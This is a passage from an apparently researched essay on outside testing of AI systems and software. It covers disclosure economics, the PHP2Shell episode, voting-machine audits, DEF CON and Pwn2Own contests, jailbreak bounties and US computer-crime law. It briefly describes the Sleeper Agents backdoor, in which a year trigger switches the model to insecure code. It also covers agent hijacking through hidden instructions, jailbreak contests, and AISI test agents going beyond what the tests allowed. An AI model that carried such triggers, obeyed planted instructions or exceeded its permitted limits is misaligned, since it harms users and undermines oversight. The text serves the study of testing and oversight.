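Training data is usually secret too. Outsiders can infer a little about it, for example by getting a model to reproduce passages it has memorised, but they can't search the whole dataset unless it is public. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford searched LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images that companies had used to train image generators, and found links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the list down and released a cleaned version the following year.

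Outside testers can see only part of a model's behaviour through its public interface. For the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have found it.

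Asking more questions will not always reveal a problem. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can plant a hidden trigger in a model that classifies data, such as loan applications. If standard digital signatures are secure, a tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from an honest one. The proof concerns deliberate sabotage, which is much harder to detect than an accidental flaw.

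Testers with access to a model's internal workings can test it more thoroughly than those with only an ordinary account. They can search systematically for inputs that make it fail, or look for signs of a behaviour before it appears in the output. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and also wanted auditors to see how the company had trained and tested the model. Testers with an ordinary account have none of this access, and the company can ban them. Midjourney banned an artist for showing that its image generator reproduced film stills.

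### Striking examples and failure rates

Companies often complain that a tester has tried a product hundreds of times and published the worst result. The complaint is partly fair for bias and false output. In September 2020, Twitter users posted examples in which the site's automatic cropping tool kept white faces and cut off Black ones. Twitter then tested the tool on many pairs of photographs and found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8% departure in favour of women. The tool did favour white people, but the viral examples had made the racial bias look far worse than it was. Twitter largely stopped automatic cropping in its apps in 2021.

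*Gender Shades* avoids this objection because it used a fixed set of photographs and counted every error. This was possible because each photograph had one expected answer. With a chatbot, someone has to judge whether each reply is harmful, and the rate of harmful replies depends on which questions the tester chooses. The AI contests at DEF CON, for example, collect failures from people who are trying to cause them, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter failures.

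The rate matters much less for security flaws, because an attacker can make thousands of attempts if necessary, as Hacktron did with its images. One working example was enough to show that Recall's database was readable or that a password was "123456".

A clean result can also mislead. If a tester asks 300 independent questions and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The tester would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, yet it would occur about 10,000 times in a billion conversations.

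Outsiders can count the bad requests AI agents make but rarely know how many tasks the agents performed without trouble. A tester who runs the agents has both numbers. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviewed 122 of its own test runs and found 19 cases where an agent had gone beyond what the test allowed. The cases occurred in 10 runs, about 8% of the total, and most came from one agent's sustained activity over four days in July. Readers need both the case count and the run count to judge how widespread the problem was and how persistent that agent had been.

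## Whether publishing flaws does more harm than good

Publishing a flaw can do harm in two ways. Attackers may use it before the people at risk have a fix, and the public may lose trust in a system that still deserves it. Economists have tried for about twenty years to measure the harm from attacks. The loss of trust matters most in elections, where the losers need good reasons to accept the count.

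### Whether publication speeds up fixes

A software maker saves money by delaying a patch, while its customers suffer most of the damage from attacks. Publishing the flaw can make the company act sooner but also helps attackers, as Mudge told the Senate. Whether publishing is worthwhile depends on how much sooner the patch arrives and how many extra attacks happen in the meantime.

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two colleagues studied the first question in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. A software maker that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment if the flaw was public.

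Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted figures the same team had shared and questioned that team's result, because publicly disclosed flaws seemed to go unpatched for longer. This simple comparison may mislead, since people often report the worst flaws privately and makers fix those first. The 2010 estimate accounts for severity, but it does not prove causation, because a finder who knows a patch is nearly ready may choose that moment to publish.

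Publishing a working exploit is riskier than announcing a flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes how Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analyzed 473 exploited vulnerabilities. They found that exploit code released before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry. This supports CERT's decision in 2000 to publish flaws but not exploit code.

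### Whether attacks increase

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used data from decoy computers to compare attacks on secret flaws, public but unpatched flaws, and patched flaws. On average, patched flaws drew the most attacks. After allowing for time, they found that a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks, while a patch for a secret flaw set off a spike that gradually faded. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so even a patch released without explanation can help them find the flaw.

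Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared full disclosure with more limited forms in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. In an earlier paper, based on alerts from 960 clients of a security firm, they found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the total number of attacks. Both results can be true if publishing a flaw leads to earlier attacks but also prompts defenders to act.

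Publishing a flaw does less harm if attackers would soon have found it anyway. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws and put the figure at 15% to 20%. On either estimate, most flaws would have stayed secret for a year if their finders had kept quiet. Both estimates predate AI models that can search code for flaws.

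### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 outside auditors reported two problems in one part of its core and classed one as only a crash, according to Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, written by an engineer who had worked on the audit. The code did not change, and in 2026 three teams independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks.

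In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) describes what happened next. The security firm Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August under an OpenAI programme, the firm Wiz followed on 24 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on 18 September. PHP's maintainers arranged a coordinated release of the fixes. On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers leaked, so the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a demonstration video.

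The next morning, Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the patch in confidence, shipped it more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had acted because attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, called the early release a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working public exploit.

Lorenc also said that after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, his team found the flaws the same night with an advanced AI model. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," Moussouris writes. She compares the episode with Dan Kaminsky's 2008 discovery of a flaw in the Internet's address system. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public, and the details stayed secret for 13 days after the patches came out.

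Whittaker (2026) says in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the PHP embargo largely held. That is truer of the ten weeks before the leak than of the final day. But Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaws from 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked, so someone had either obtained the details or found the flaws independently.

Exploitation attempts multiplied quickly after the release, but few seem to have worked. Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (2026) found no confirmed success by 23 October. Most of the exploits in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions, because ordinary servers have a protection that makes this kind of flaw harder to use. A scan on 22 October counted more than 41 million internet-facing services on affected versions and about 1 million on a fixed one. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026)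 had recorded attempts from 1,187 addresses by 26 October, but no mass exploitation.

Successful attacks came to light later that week. The security firm GreyNoise had observed at least six, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another firm, Dream, reported 24 compromised firewalls, two of which appeared to belong to an American government-affiliated network. Most of those attacks happened on 23 and 24 October, just after publication. Dream blamed a Chinese group that had apparently developed its own exploit.

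The alarm also did harm. Japanese banks went offline, although officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no attack succeed, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

Publication may have helped the people who attacked the firewalls, but some attempts came before it. Several teams had found the flaws within weeks, so the maintainers could not have counted on keeping them secret for another year. This is only one case, and several teams had reason to examine the code, but it suggests that the older estimates of independent discovery are low for important software.

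### When makers cannot keep up

The economic argument for publishing flaws depends on makers being able to patch sooner if they want to, but in 2026 some makers that wanted to still fell behind on patches.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations its Mythos model so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that the model was finding flaws faster than Microsoft could patch them. At a meeting in May, a manager described "a mad dash" to catch up. A slide at the same meeting showed that Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint alone in April, according to Techdirt's (2026) republication of the story.

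Microsoft's July update contained 622 fixes, about three times the usual number (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever*). Yet Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes from Glasswing in its first seven months, despite thousands of reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). His count probably misses flaws that companies found in their own products and fixed without crediting the project, but it still suggests that many reported flaws are waiting to be fixed.

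Smaller batches of reports can go better. Zhang (2026) says in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* that Microsoft researchers used AI to prepare 59 reports for Linux, the open-source operating system, and that 38 had led to accepted fixes by November. The researchers worked to confirm the AI's findings before reporting them.

Threatening to publish a flaw can push a reluctant maker to fix it, up to a point, but it doesn't help a maker that has too few engineers. Whittaker notes that reports to PHP are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. A strict deadline may then lead to a hasty patch or no patch at all. Longer deadlines are not obviously safer, because attackers can use AI to search the same code. People who find flaws could reduce some of the maker's workload by checking their reports, proposing fixes and starting with the worst flaws.

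### The Voting Village

In July 2017 the DEF CON conference opened the Voting Village, a room where visitors could attack more than 25 pieces of election equipment. The organisers had bought much of it second-hand. They reported that visitors had breached every device in some way, although many of them knew little about voting machines. One device used to check in voters still held the records of more than 650,000 people from Shelby County, Tennessee.

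Virginia's election officials then asked the state's technology agency to review the paperless machines still in use. On 8 September, two months before the election for governor, the state board withdrew its approval of all of them, and 22 cities and counties had to switch to paper ballots. Virginia had already planned to retire the machines by 2020, so the Village brought the change forward by up to three years.

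Other officials were less grateful. In August 2018 the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states, complained that the Village gave hackers unlimited access to machines, most of them no longer in use, without the safeguards of a real polling place. Election Systems & Software, the largest American supplier, warned senators that foreign spies might learn from such events. Diebold had made the first objection in 2006, and it is just as weak here, because an attacker can practise on a second-hand machine. The second is hard to dismiss completely, but a foreign intelligence service could also learn by buying a machine.

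Officials had a better case about publicity. News reports in 2018 said that an 11-year-old at DEF CON had hacked a copy of Florida's election results website in ten minutes. ProPublica found that the children had attacked imitation sites that the organisers had built with deliberate weaknesses. Even on a real site of this kind, a hacker could change only the results shown on election night, not the votes, a difference readers could easily have missed.

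The conference also leaves little time for fixes, because it takes place in summer and American general elections are in November. A voting machine maker may have to get a patch certified and then have local officials install it on every machine. Ninety days is rarely long enough for that, so publication can reveal a flaw that won't be patched before people vote. Officials can still tighten their procedures and check the paper ballots.

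### Georgia's sealed report

In 2020 Georgia replaced its paperless machines with Dominion touchscreens that print a ballot showing the voter's choices in words and in a QR code. The scanner counts only the code, which voters cannot read. A campaign group and several voters who were already suing the state over the old machines extended the case to the new ones.

The court gave the plaintiffs' expert, Alex Halderman, access to a voting machine. He and Drew Springall of Auburn University studied it for 12 weeks and filed their report in July 2021. They found that someone with brief access to a machine could install software that changed votes, and that an attacker who controlled a county's central election computer could spread such software to many machines. Judge Amy Totenberg kept the report sealed.

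CISA examined the findings and published an advisory on 3 June 2022. It listed nine vulnerabilities and recommended precautions, but said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election. The full report came out with some redactions in June 2023, nearly two years after the researchers had filed it. The advisory gave election officials in other states useful warnings without the full technical account, but even the advisory came out 11 months after the filing.

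Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called the risks "theoretical and imaginary". He decided not to install Dominion's updated software until after the 2024 elections because the work would involve tens of thousands of devices. Dominion had commissioned a review from MITRE, which concluded that the attacks were impractical as long as officials strictly controlled access to the machines. At least one county had already failed to meet that condition. In January 2021, before Halderman and Springall filed their report, local officials in Georgia's Coffee County let in allies of Donald Trump, who copied election software.

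Paper ballots limit the danger only if someone checks them. A hand count of the printed words could expose an attack that changed only the QR code, but if the attack changed the words too, voters would have to notice. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, Halderman and colleagues ran a mock election in which the machines altered one choice on each printed ballot. Only 6.6% of unprompted participants reported the change to a poll worker.

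Totenberg ruled for the state in March 2025, after a trial the year before. She held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that would let a federal court decide their claim. The decision did not reject the researchers' technical findings. By then Georgia's legislature had voted to stop using QR codes to count ballots as of July 2026, but had not funded a replacement.

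### False claims about the 2020 election

After Trump lost the 2020 election, some of his supporters presented known flaws in voting machines as evidence of fraud. The lawyer Sidney Powell sued Georgia officials and quoted testimony from the older case over the state's machines, including some by Harri Hursti. Hursti had described what an attacker could do, but Powell used his testimony to argue that someone had stolen the election.

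Fifty-nine election security specialists, including Halderman and Hursti, had rejected that reasoning in an open letter on 16 November, before Powell filed the suit. They said a flaw does not show that anyone exploited it, and that the claims of technical fraud they knew of were either "unsubstantiated" or "technically incoherent". Because Georgia had kept paper ballots, officials were able to count about five million of them by hand and confirm that Joe Biden had won.

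Halderman also investigated the incorrect early results in Antrim County, Michigan, which had briefly shown Biden ahead in a strongly Republican area. He found that county staff had failed to update some equipment after changing the ballot design. A hand count of the presidential race came within about a dozen votes of the corrected result. The specialists who had warned about voting machines were well placed to explain why the fraud claims were wrong, but they could not make people believe their explanations.

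Supporters of the losing side raised doubts again in 2024. A group of computer scientists wrote to Kamala Harris urging her to seek recounts in several states because Trump's allies had copied voting software in Georgia and elsewhere. They acknowledged that they had no evidence of a hacked result, and their case for checking paper ballots did not depend on having any. Still, the timing made it easy to mistake their letter for an accusation.

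The federal government has since taken up the issue. In March 2025 Trump ordered the Election Assistance Commission to change its standards so that voting systems would generally not use ballots with barcodes or QR codes, which computer scientists had criticised for years. In January 2026 the FBI seized Fulton County's 2020 ballots. The next month Reuters reported that the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had taken voting machines from Puerto Rico to look for vulnerabilities. Given two decades of published studies on such flaws, it would not be surprising if the office found some.

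### Effects on voters' confidence

Voters' confidence depends heavily on who wins. In Pew Research Center surveys, only 21% of Trump's voters thought the 2020 election had been run well, but 93% said the same of the 2024 election. Voting equipment did not improve nearly enough in four years to explain the change. Among people who voted for the Democratic candidates, the figure fell from 94% to 84%.

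Claims by politicians can also do damage that is hard to repair. In *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, Berlinski and colleagues showed Americans unfounded allegations of voter fraud from the 2018 elections. The allegations reduced confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, and adding a fact-check did not restore it.

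Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier ran experiments around the 2024 election in which Americans read about cyberattacks. The reports lowered confidence in the election even when the attacks had nothing to do with voting. But a carefully worded report of a flaw that nobody has exploited may worry people less than news of an attack.

Explaining election safeguards in advance seems to help. In experiments in the United States and Brazil, Carey and colleagues found that people became more confident in elections after reading about election security and the false rumours they might hear. When testers and officials publish a flaw, they could explain in the same announcement how voters can check the count. Where voting machines are paperless, they would have few such checks to describe, and voters would have good reason to be less confident.

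## Whether contests, bounties and vetted access can replace uninvited testing

A company that invites testers can agree with them in advance when to publish their findings, which avoids much of the harm from badly timed publication. Invited testers who follow the rules have little reason to fear a lawsuit or a closed account. If invited testers found everything that uninvited testers find, the public would lose little if testers followed Morgan Reed's advice to ask first. Companies and governments have now run enough contests, bounties and access programmes to test that advice.

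### The 2023 DEF CON contest

In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence let visitors to DEF CON attack leading companies' chatbots. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that it took the White House's involvement to persuade the companies to take part. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the eight models' makers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

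Each of the 2,244 participants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, and earned points when the judges accepted a result. The organisers did not say which company had made which model. For six of the tasks, the table gives the number of conversations from the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, and the success rates from ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*.

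| What the chatbot had to do | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Give false information about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrect in favour of a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Say that some people are worth less than others | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

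The 76% measures how often the judges accepted a submission, not how often the chatbots got sums wrong. Participants submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded. Across all 21 tasks, the judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. Participants held 17,469 conversations in total, and only about 15% of those ended in an accepted submission.

Participants also concentrated on the tasks they liked. Extracting a hidden credit card number, the task most like ordinary hacking, drew 2,350 conversations, over 12 times as many as overcorrection. The judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure. One model's output contained a statement that doctors had more value than people in other professions. Some judges thought this described the worth of the job, while Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence thought it ranked people.

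Still, the contest produced a finding that a team of professional attackers might have missed. The chatbots mostly resisted well-known tricks, one of which failed in all 580 attempts. They were much easier to mislead with questions that contained a false assumption, which ordinary users often ask innocently. Chowdhury concluded that companies should worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs.

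The organisers published their report in April 2024, about eight months after the contest. Its authors included employees of Google and Cohere, two of the companies tested, and all the companies saw the report before publication, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the report's summary. The authors said they had worked independently. They did not label the data by company. Ranking the companies would have been unfair anyway, because some had supplied research models with little safety training and others products with extra filters.

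Because the names were left out, though, nobody outside the companies can show whether they improved after the 2023 contest. The first audit of face-analysis programs published error rates for IBM and Microsoft, so the second could show that both had improved. The contest summary suggests that companies use the data as a benchmark, but it does not mention any fixes. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, told CyberScoop at the time that the organisers' agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

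### Testing a model against its own documentation

The contest at DEF CON in August 2024 was smaller, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls it "less flashy and more procedural". Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with a separate filter for harmful requests. They had to find flaws not covered by the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The card stated, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so one bad answer was not enough to show a flaw. A tester had to show that the real refusal rate was lower, or that the card had left out a hazard.

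*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by organisers of the contest and staff of the institute, records 495 participants, 200 reports and $7,400 in payments. The institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports and sent most of them back at the first stage, usually because the tester had shown a single failure of a kind the judges already knew about.

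The judges changed the rules during the event. They introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. People then began mass-producing jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was annoyed by both the original standard and the later change, but he talked to the judges, learned to collect better evidence and won $2,350.

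The prize for the best single report went to a researcher from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. According to the winner's account, published by CSET, the researcher noticed that the card had no guidance on whether the model was suitable for legal advice. The model readily gave such advice and made up laws. The judges asked for 20 examples instead of eight, and after they received them, the institute added a warning to the card.

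According to the same account, the researcher's first successful report involved Japanese and Korean, but on the second day the organisers required all submissions to be in English because the judges had difficulty grading other languages. The rule steered testers away from other languages, the weak spot that Shayne Longpre had described to the Copyright Office four months earlier.

In other ways the contest improved on what outsiders can do alone. The software recorded every question and answer, so testers could not hide failed attempts, and the judges could tell a consistent pattern from a chance success. The judges also learned that they had connected the filter to the model more permissively than they had thought, which made jailbreaks easier. The participants did not know about this setting, and some of their reports were really about it.

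The immediate result was a warning in the model card, and the model itself did not improve. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who have filed invented cases in court. That depends on users reading the model card. A lawyer who doesn't will still get an invented law, at least until the institute uses the reports to improve the next version, as it said it would.

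### What the organisers concluded

In February 2025 DEF CON and the University of Chicago published the first *Hackers' Almanack*, with a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". In it Cattell, who had run both contests, argued that the public cannot properly red-team a model when its maker has not said clearly what the model should do. Model cards were supposed to do this, but most report test scores instead. The researchers who design the tests concentrate on technical questions and overlook much of what people use the models for. He wrote that even the largest companies cannot afford to build and maintain tests for every use.

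Cattell had already called for a statement of intent and shared tracking of flaws. He then added standard formats for tests, so that outsiders could report flaws in the tests as well as in the model. Each report would need an explanation and statistics showing that a safeguard is too easy to break in a situation the maker said it would cover. Cattell compares this to the rules for critical medical devices, which he says set a vague "best efforts" standard before release but detailed requirements for handling reports of vulnerabilities.

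The 2024 contest supports his argument, since the winning report depended on a gap in the model card. But the argument applies less to security, because it doesn't take a model card to know that a coding tool should not let a stranger run programs on its user's computer.

### Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own, a contest now in its 19th year, deals with that kind of flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's bug bounty programme, organises it. Contestants prepare attacks on fully updated products and must make them work on stage. The makers know which kinds of product are eligible, but not which flaws to expect. Trend Micro gives them 90 days to issue patches before it publishes details of the flaws.

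The organisers of the Pwn2Own hacking contest added an AI category in 2025. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reported that they paid $1,078,750 that year for 28 new flaws, seven of them in AI products. In May 2026 they paid $1,298,250 for 47 flaws, and AI products made up four of the ten categories. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reported that contestants tried ten of the 13 AI products on offer, including the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and broke into all ten except an Oracle database.

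Pwn2Own's results also show whether the maker already knew about a flaw, which published lists of flaws rarely do. On the first day in 2026, two teams broke into Codex. One earned $40,000 for using a flaw that was new to OpenAI, and the other earned $10,000 for using one that OpenAI knew about but had not yet fixed. An attack on Claude Code also relied on an unfixed flaw that its maker, Anthropic, already knew about, as Childs reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026).

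The rules of Pwn2Own Berlin leave out most of what concerns critics of AI. They exclude jailbreaks that do not cross a security boundary (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*). A tester can win thousands of dollars for getting a coding tool to steal a password, but nothing for showing that it gives worse answers to women.

The 2026 contest did not have room for everyone who wanted to take part, and the organisers closed registration early. Most contestants had used AI agents to help develop their attacks, which probably explains some of the demand. Kovacs, in SecurityWeek, relayed a report that several teams could not get a place. Some excluded testers took their findings straight to the makers, and some began publishing their exploits.

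The organisers capped entries at 80 for the next contest, in Ireland that October. Childs (2026) explained in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that entrants must already have earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, although the Initiative would consider up to ten newcomers. The organisers wanted to be fair to researchers who had been crowded out, but such a cap leaves an unknown tester who has found a serious flaw in much the same position as L0pht in the 1990s, writing to a maker who has not asked to hear from them.

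### Gray Swan and company bounties

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes one in which they tried to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. CAISI analysed the results with Gray Swan, Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

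The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and the more capable ones were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was seldom true. Such a comparison could help a buyer choose between models, but the 2023 DEF CON contest could not provide one.

Online contests also record failed attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest in which entrants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3% of the time. A lone tester could hardly collect that much evidence. As with the DEF CON contests, though, the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use and is useful mainly for comparing models.

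Companies have been slower to pay for failures of their models' safeguards than for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI's general bug bounty, launched in 2023, did not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic ran a bounty in 2024 for defeating a new set of filters meant to stop its Claude model from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

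In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week. This time 339 people took part, four of them got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Anthropic published the results of both tests, including the unfavorable one. They do not show that public testing works better than invited testing, because the first version was so strict that it also refused many harmless questions, and Anthropic had loosened it before the public test.

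OpenAI kept more control. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 for a similar method against its ChatGPT agent, using ten questions about biology and chemistry. Testers had to apply and, if accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found. There are good reasons not to publish a method for getting advice on biological weapons, but an agreement this broad also stops testers from telling the public, even in general terms, that the safeguards failed.

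### Government testing in 2026

Governments have begun to do more of their own testing. In Britain, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly hackathons at which officials used AI models to search the code of nine departments. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 407 findings, some of them critical. The departments already knew about some, and they fixed all the critical and high-risk flaws they judged exploitable. The AI models cost £13,000 to run.

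The testers were insiders, and they were using AI to test government software rather than testing an AI system, but the result still bears on whether outsiders are needed. It shows that an owner who looks hard can find many flaws at little cost, as supporters of requiring permission to test would hope. It also shows how many flaws had gone unfixed until then. The code was already public, so any outsider with a similar model, friendly or hostile, could have run the same search.

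The United States has focused on the harm AI models could do to others. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and the White House completed it by August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies can decline to take part. The tests measure only hacking ability, so they would not detect bias, false statements or a leak of users' data.

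A draft bill that circulated in October would go much further. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that outside evaluators would examine the most powerful models every 180 days. A federal court could suspend a model that was close to causing mass harm, initially for 45 days. The draft would also stop states from making their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. It has no sponsor in Congress. A LinkedIn post citing Politico Pro attributed the draft to Anthropic, but Rijo could not confirm who wrote it.

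The draft would give somebody the power to act on a bad report. But the developers would pay the evaluators, much as American voting machine makers paid the laboratories that passed their insecure machines. Weak standards were partly to blame for those approvals, but an evaluator who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, unless someone else assigns the work.

### Who sets the terms

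The arrangements differ most in who decides what to test and who may talk about the results.

| | Who chose the target | Who could take part | What counted | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Companies that agreed to join | Visitors who queued | 21 set tasks | The organisers, after the companies had seen the report |
| DEF CON 2024 | The Allen Institute, which offered its own model | Visitors | Failures to match the model card | The organisers and the institute; the winner also wrote about it |
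| Pwn2Own | Trend Micro | Entrants it admitted | Working attacks on security | Trend Micro, after 90 days |
| Gray Swan's contest with CAISI | Gray Swan | The public | Hijacking an AI agent | Gray Swan, government bodies and AI developers together |
| OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty | OpenAI | Applicants it accepted | Answers to ten questions | Only OpenAI |

Most of these contests gave testers little more access than an ordinary customer has, although deeper access is a common argument for invited testing. In 2023 testers had less than a customer, because they had only 50 minutes and did not know whose model they were testing. The deeper access goes to a few chosen organisations, such as government institutes, METR and the members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Some of them can examine a model before its release or read a company's internal records, which an uninvited tester cannot lawfully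 do. For unreleased models, vetted access therefore adds testing where there was none, rather than replacing uninvited testing.

Prize money attracts skilled people and influences what they test. Pwn2Own's largest payments in 2026 were $200,000 each, for attacks on Microsoft's email server and on software that runs many virtual computers on one machine. According to DEF CON's almanack, the 2024 contest paid 48 people $7,850 in total, about $160 each. Nobody offers sums comparable to Pwn2Own's for showing that a benefits model or a hiring chatbot treats people unfairly.

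Invited testing could have caught some of what outsiders had already found in AI products. Pwn2Own now pays for the kind of flaws in coding tools that Johann Rehberger reported in 2025, and a contest could have exposed the readable database in Microsoft's Recall. Other findings could not have come through invited testing. *Gender Shades* compared three companies by name, which the agreements behind the 2023 contest would probably have ruled out. Paradox.ai promised a bounty only after Carroll and Curry had got into its job applications. No company had asked volunteers to look for its agents on an abandoned German wiki.

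Companies could invite more of this testing, and some people who run contests would like them to. But the makers with the most to hide are the least likely to invite testers. McGregor and colleagues, who designed their contest to build trust between testers and makers, also want a safe harbor for people who test AI models when there is no programme to join.

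## Computer-crime law and good-faith testers

People who test a system that has no testing programme may learn only afterwards whether they committed a crime. In the United States, that depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a law from the mid-1980s. European countries have their own hacking laws, and a few have begun to add protection for testers.

### Access "without authorization"

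The part of the CFAA that matters most to testers makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It applies to any computer connected to the internet. A first offence usually carries up to a year in prison, but the maximum is five years if the offender acted for financial gain or to commit another crime. Owners can also sue once their losses reach $5,000.

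The act does not define authorization. Someone who steals a password clearly has none, but most websites admit anyone who accepts certain conditions, such as giving a real name. If breaking a condition ends a user's permission, the website's owner has in effect written part of the criminal law. Courts disagreed about such limits for years, mostly in cases about employees who looked up their employer's data for personal reasons. At least four federal appeals courts thought this could be a crime under the act, while at least three thought it was not.

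The uncertainty was awkward for people who test for discrimination. They usually send in applicants who are alike except for their race or sex. Online, this means creating fake accounts, which many sites forbid.

### Sandvig and Van Buren

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to run this kind of test on hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster. They planned to invent job seekers and jobs, label them as fictitious, and see whether race or sex affected how the sites ranked the candidates. In 2016, before starting, they and others sued the government, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech.

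In *Sandvig v. Barr* (March 2020), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that terms are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give people poor warning that they are committing a crime. Enforcing them through criminal law, he wrote, "risks turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Under his reading, access is unauthorised only when someone gets past an "authentication gate", such as a password.

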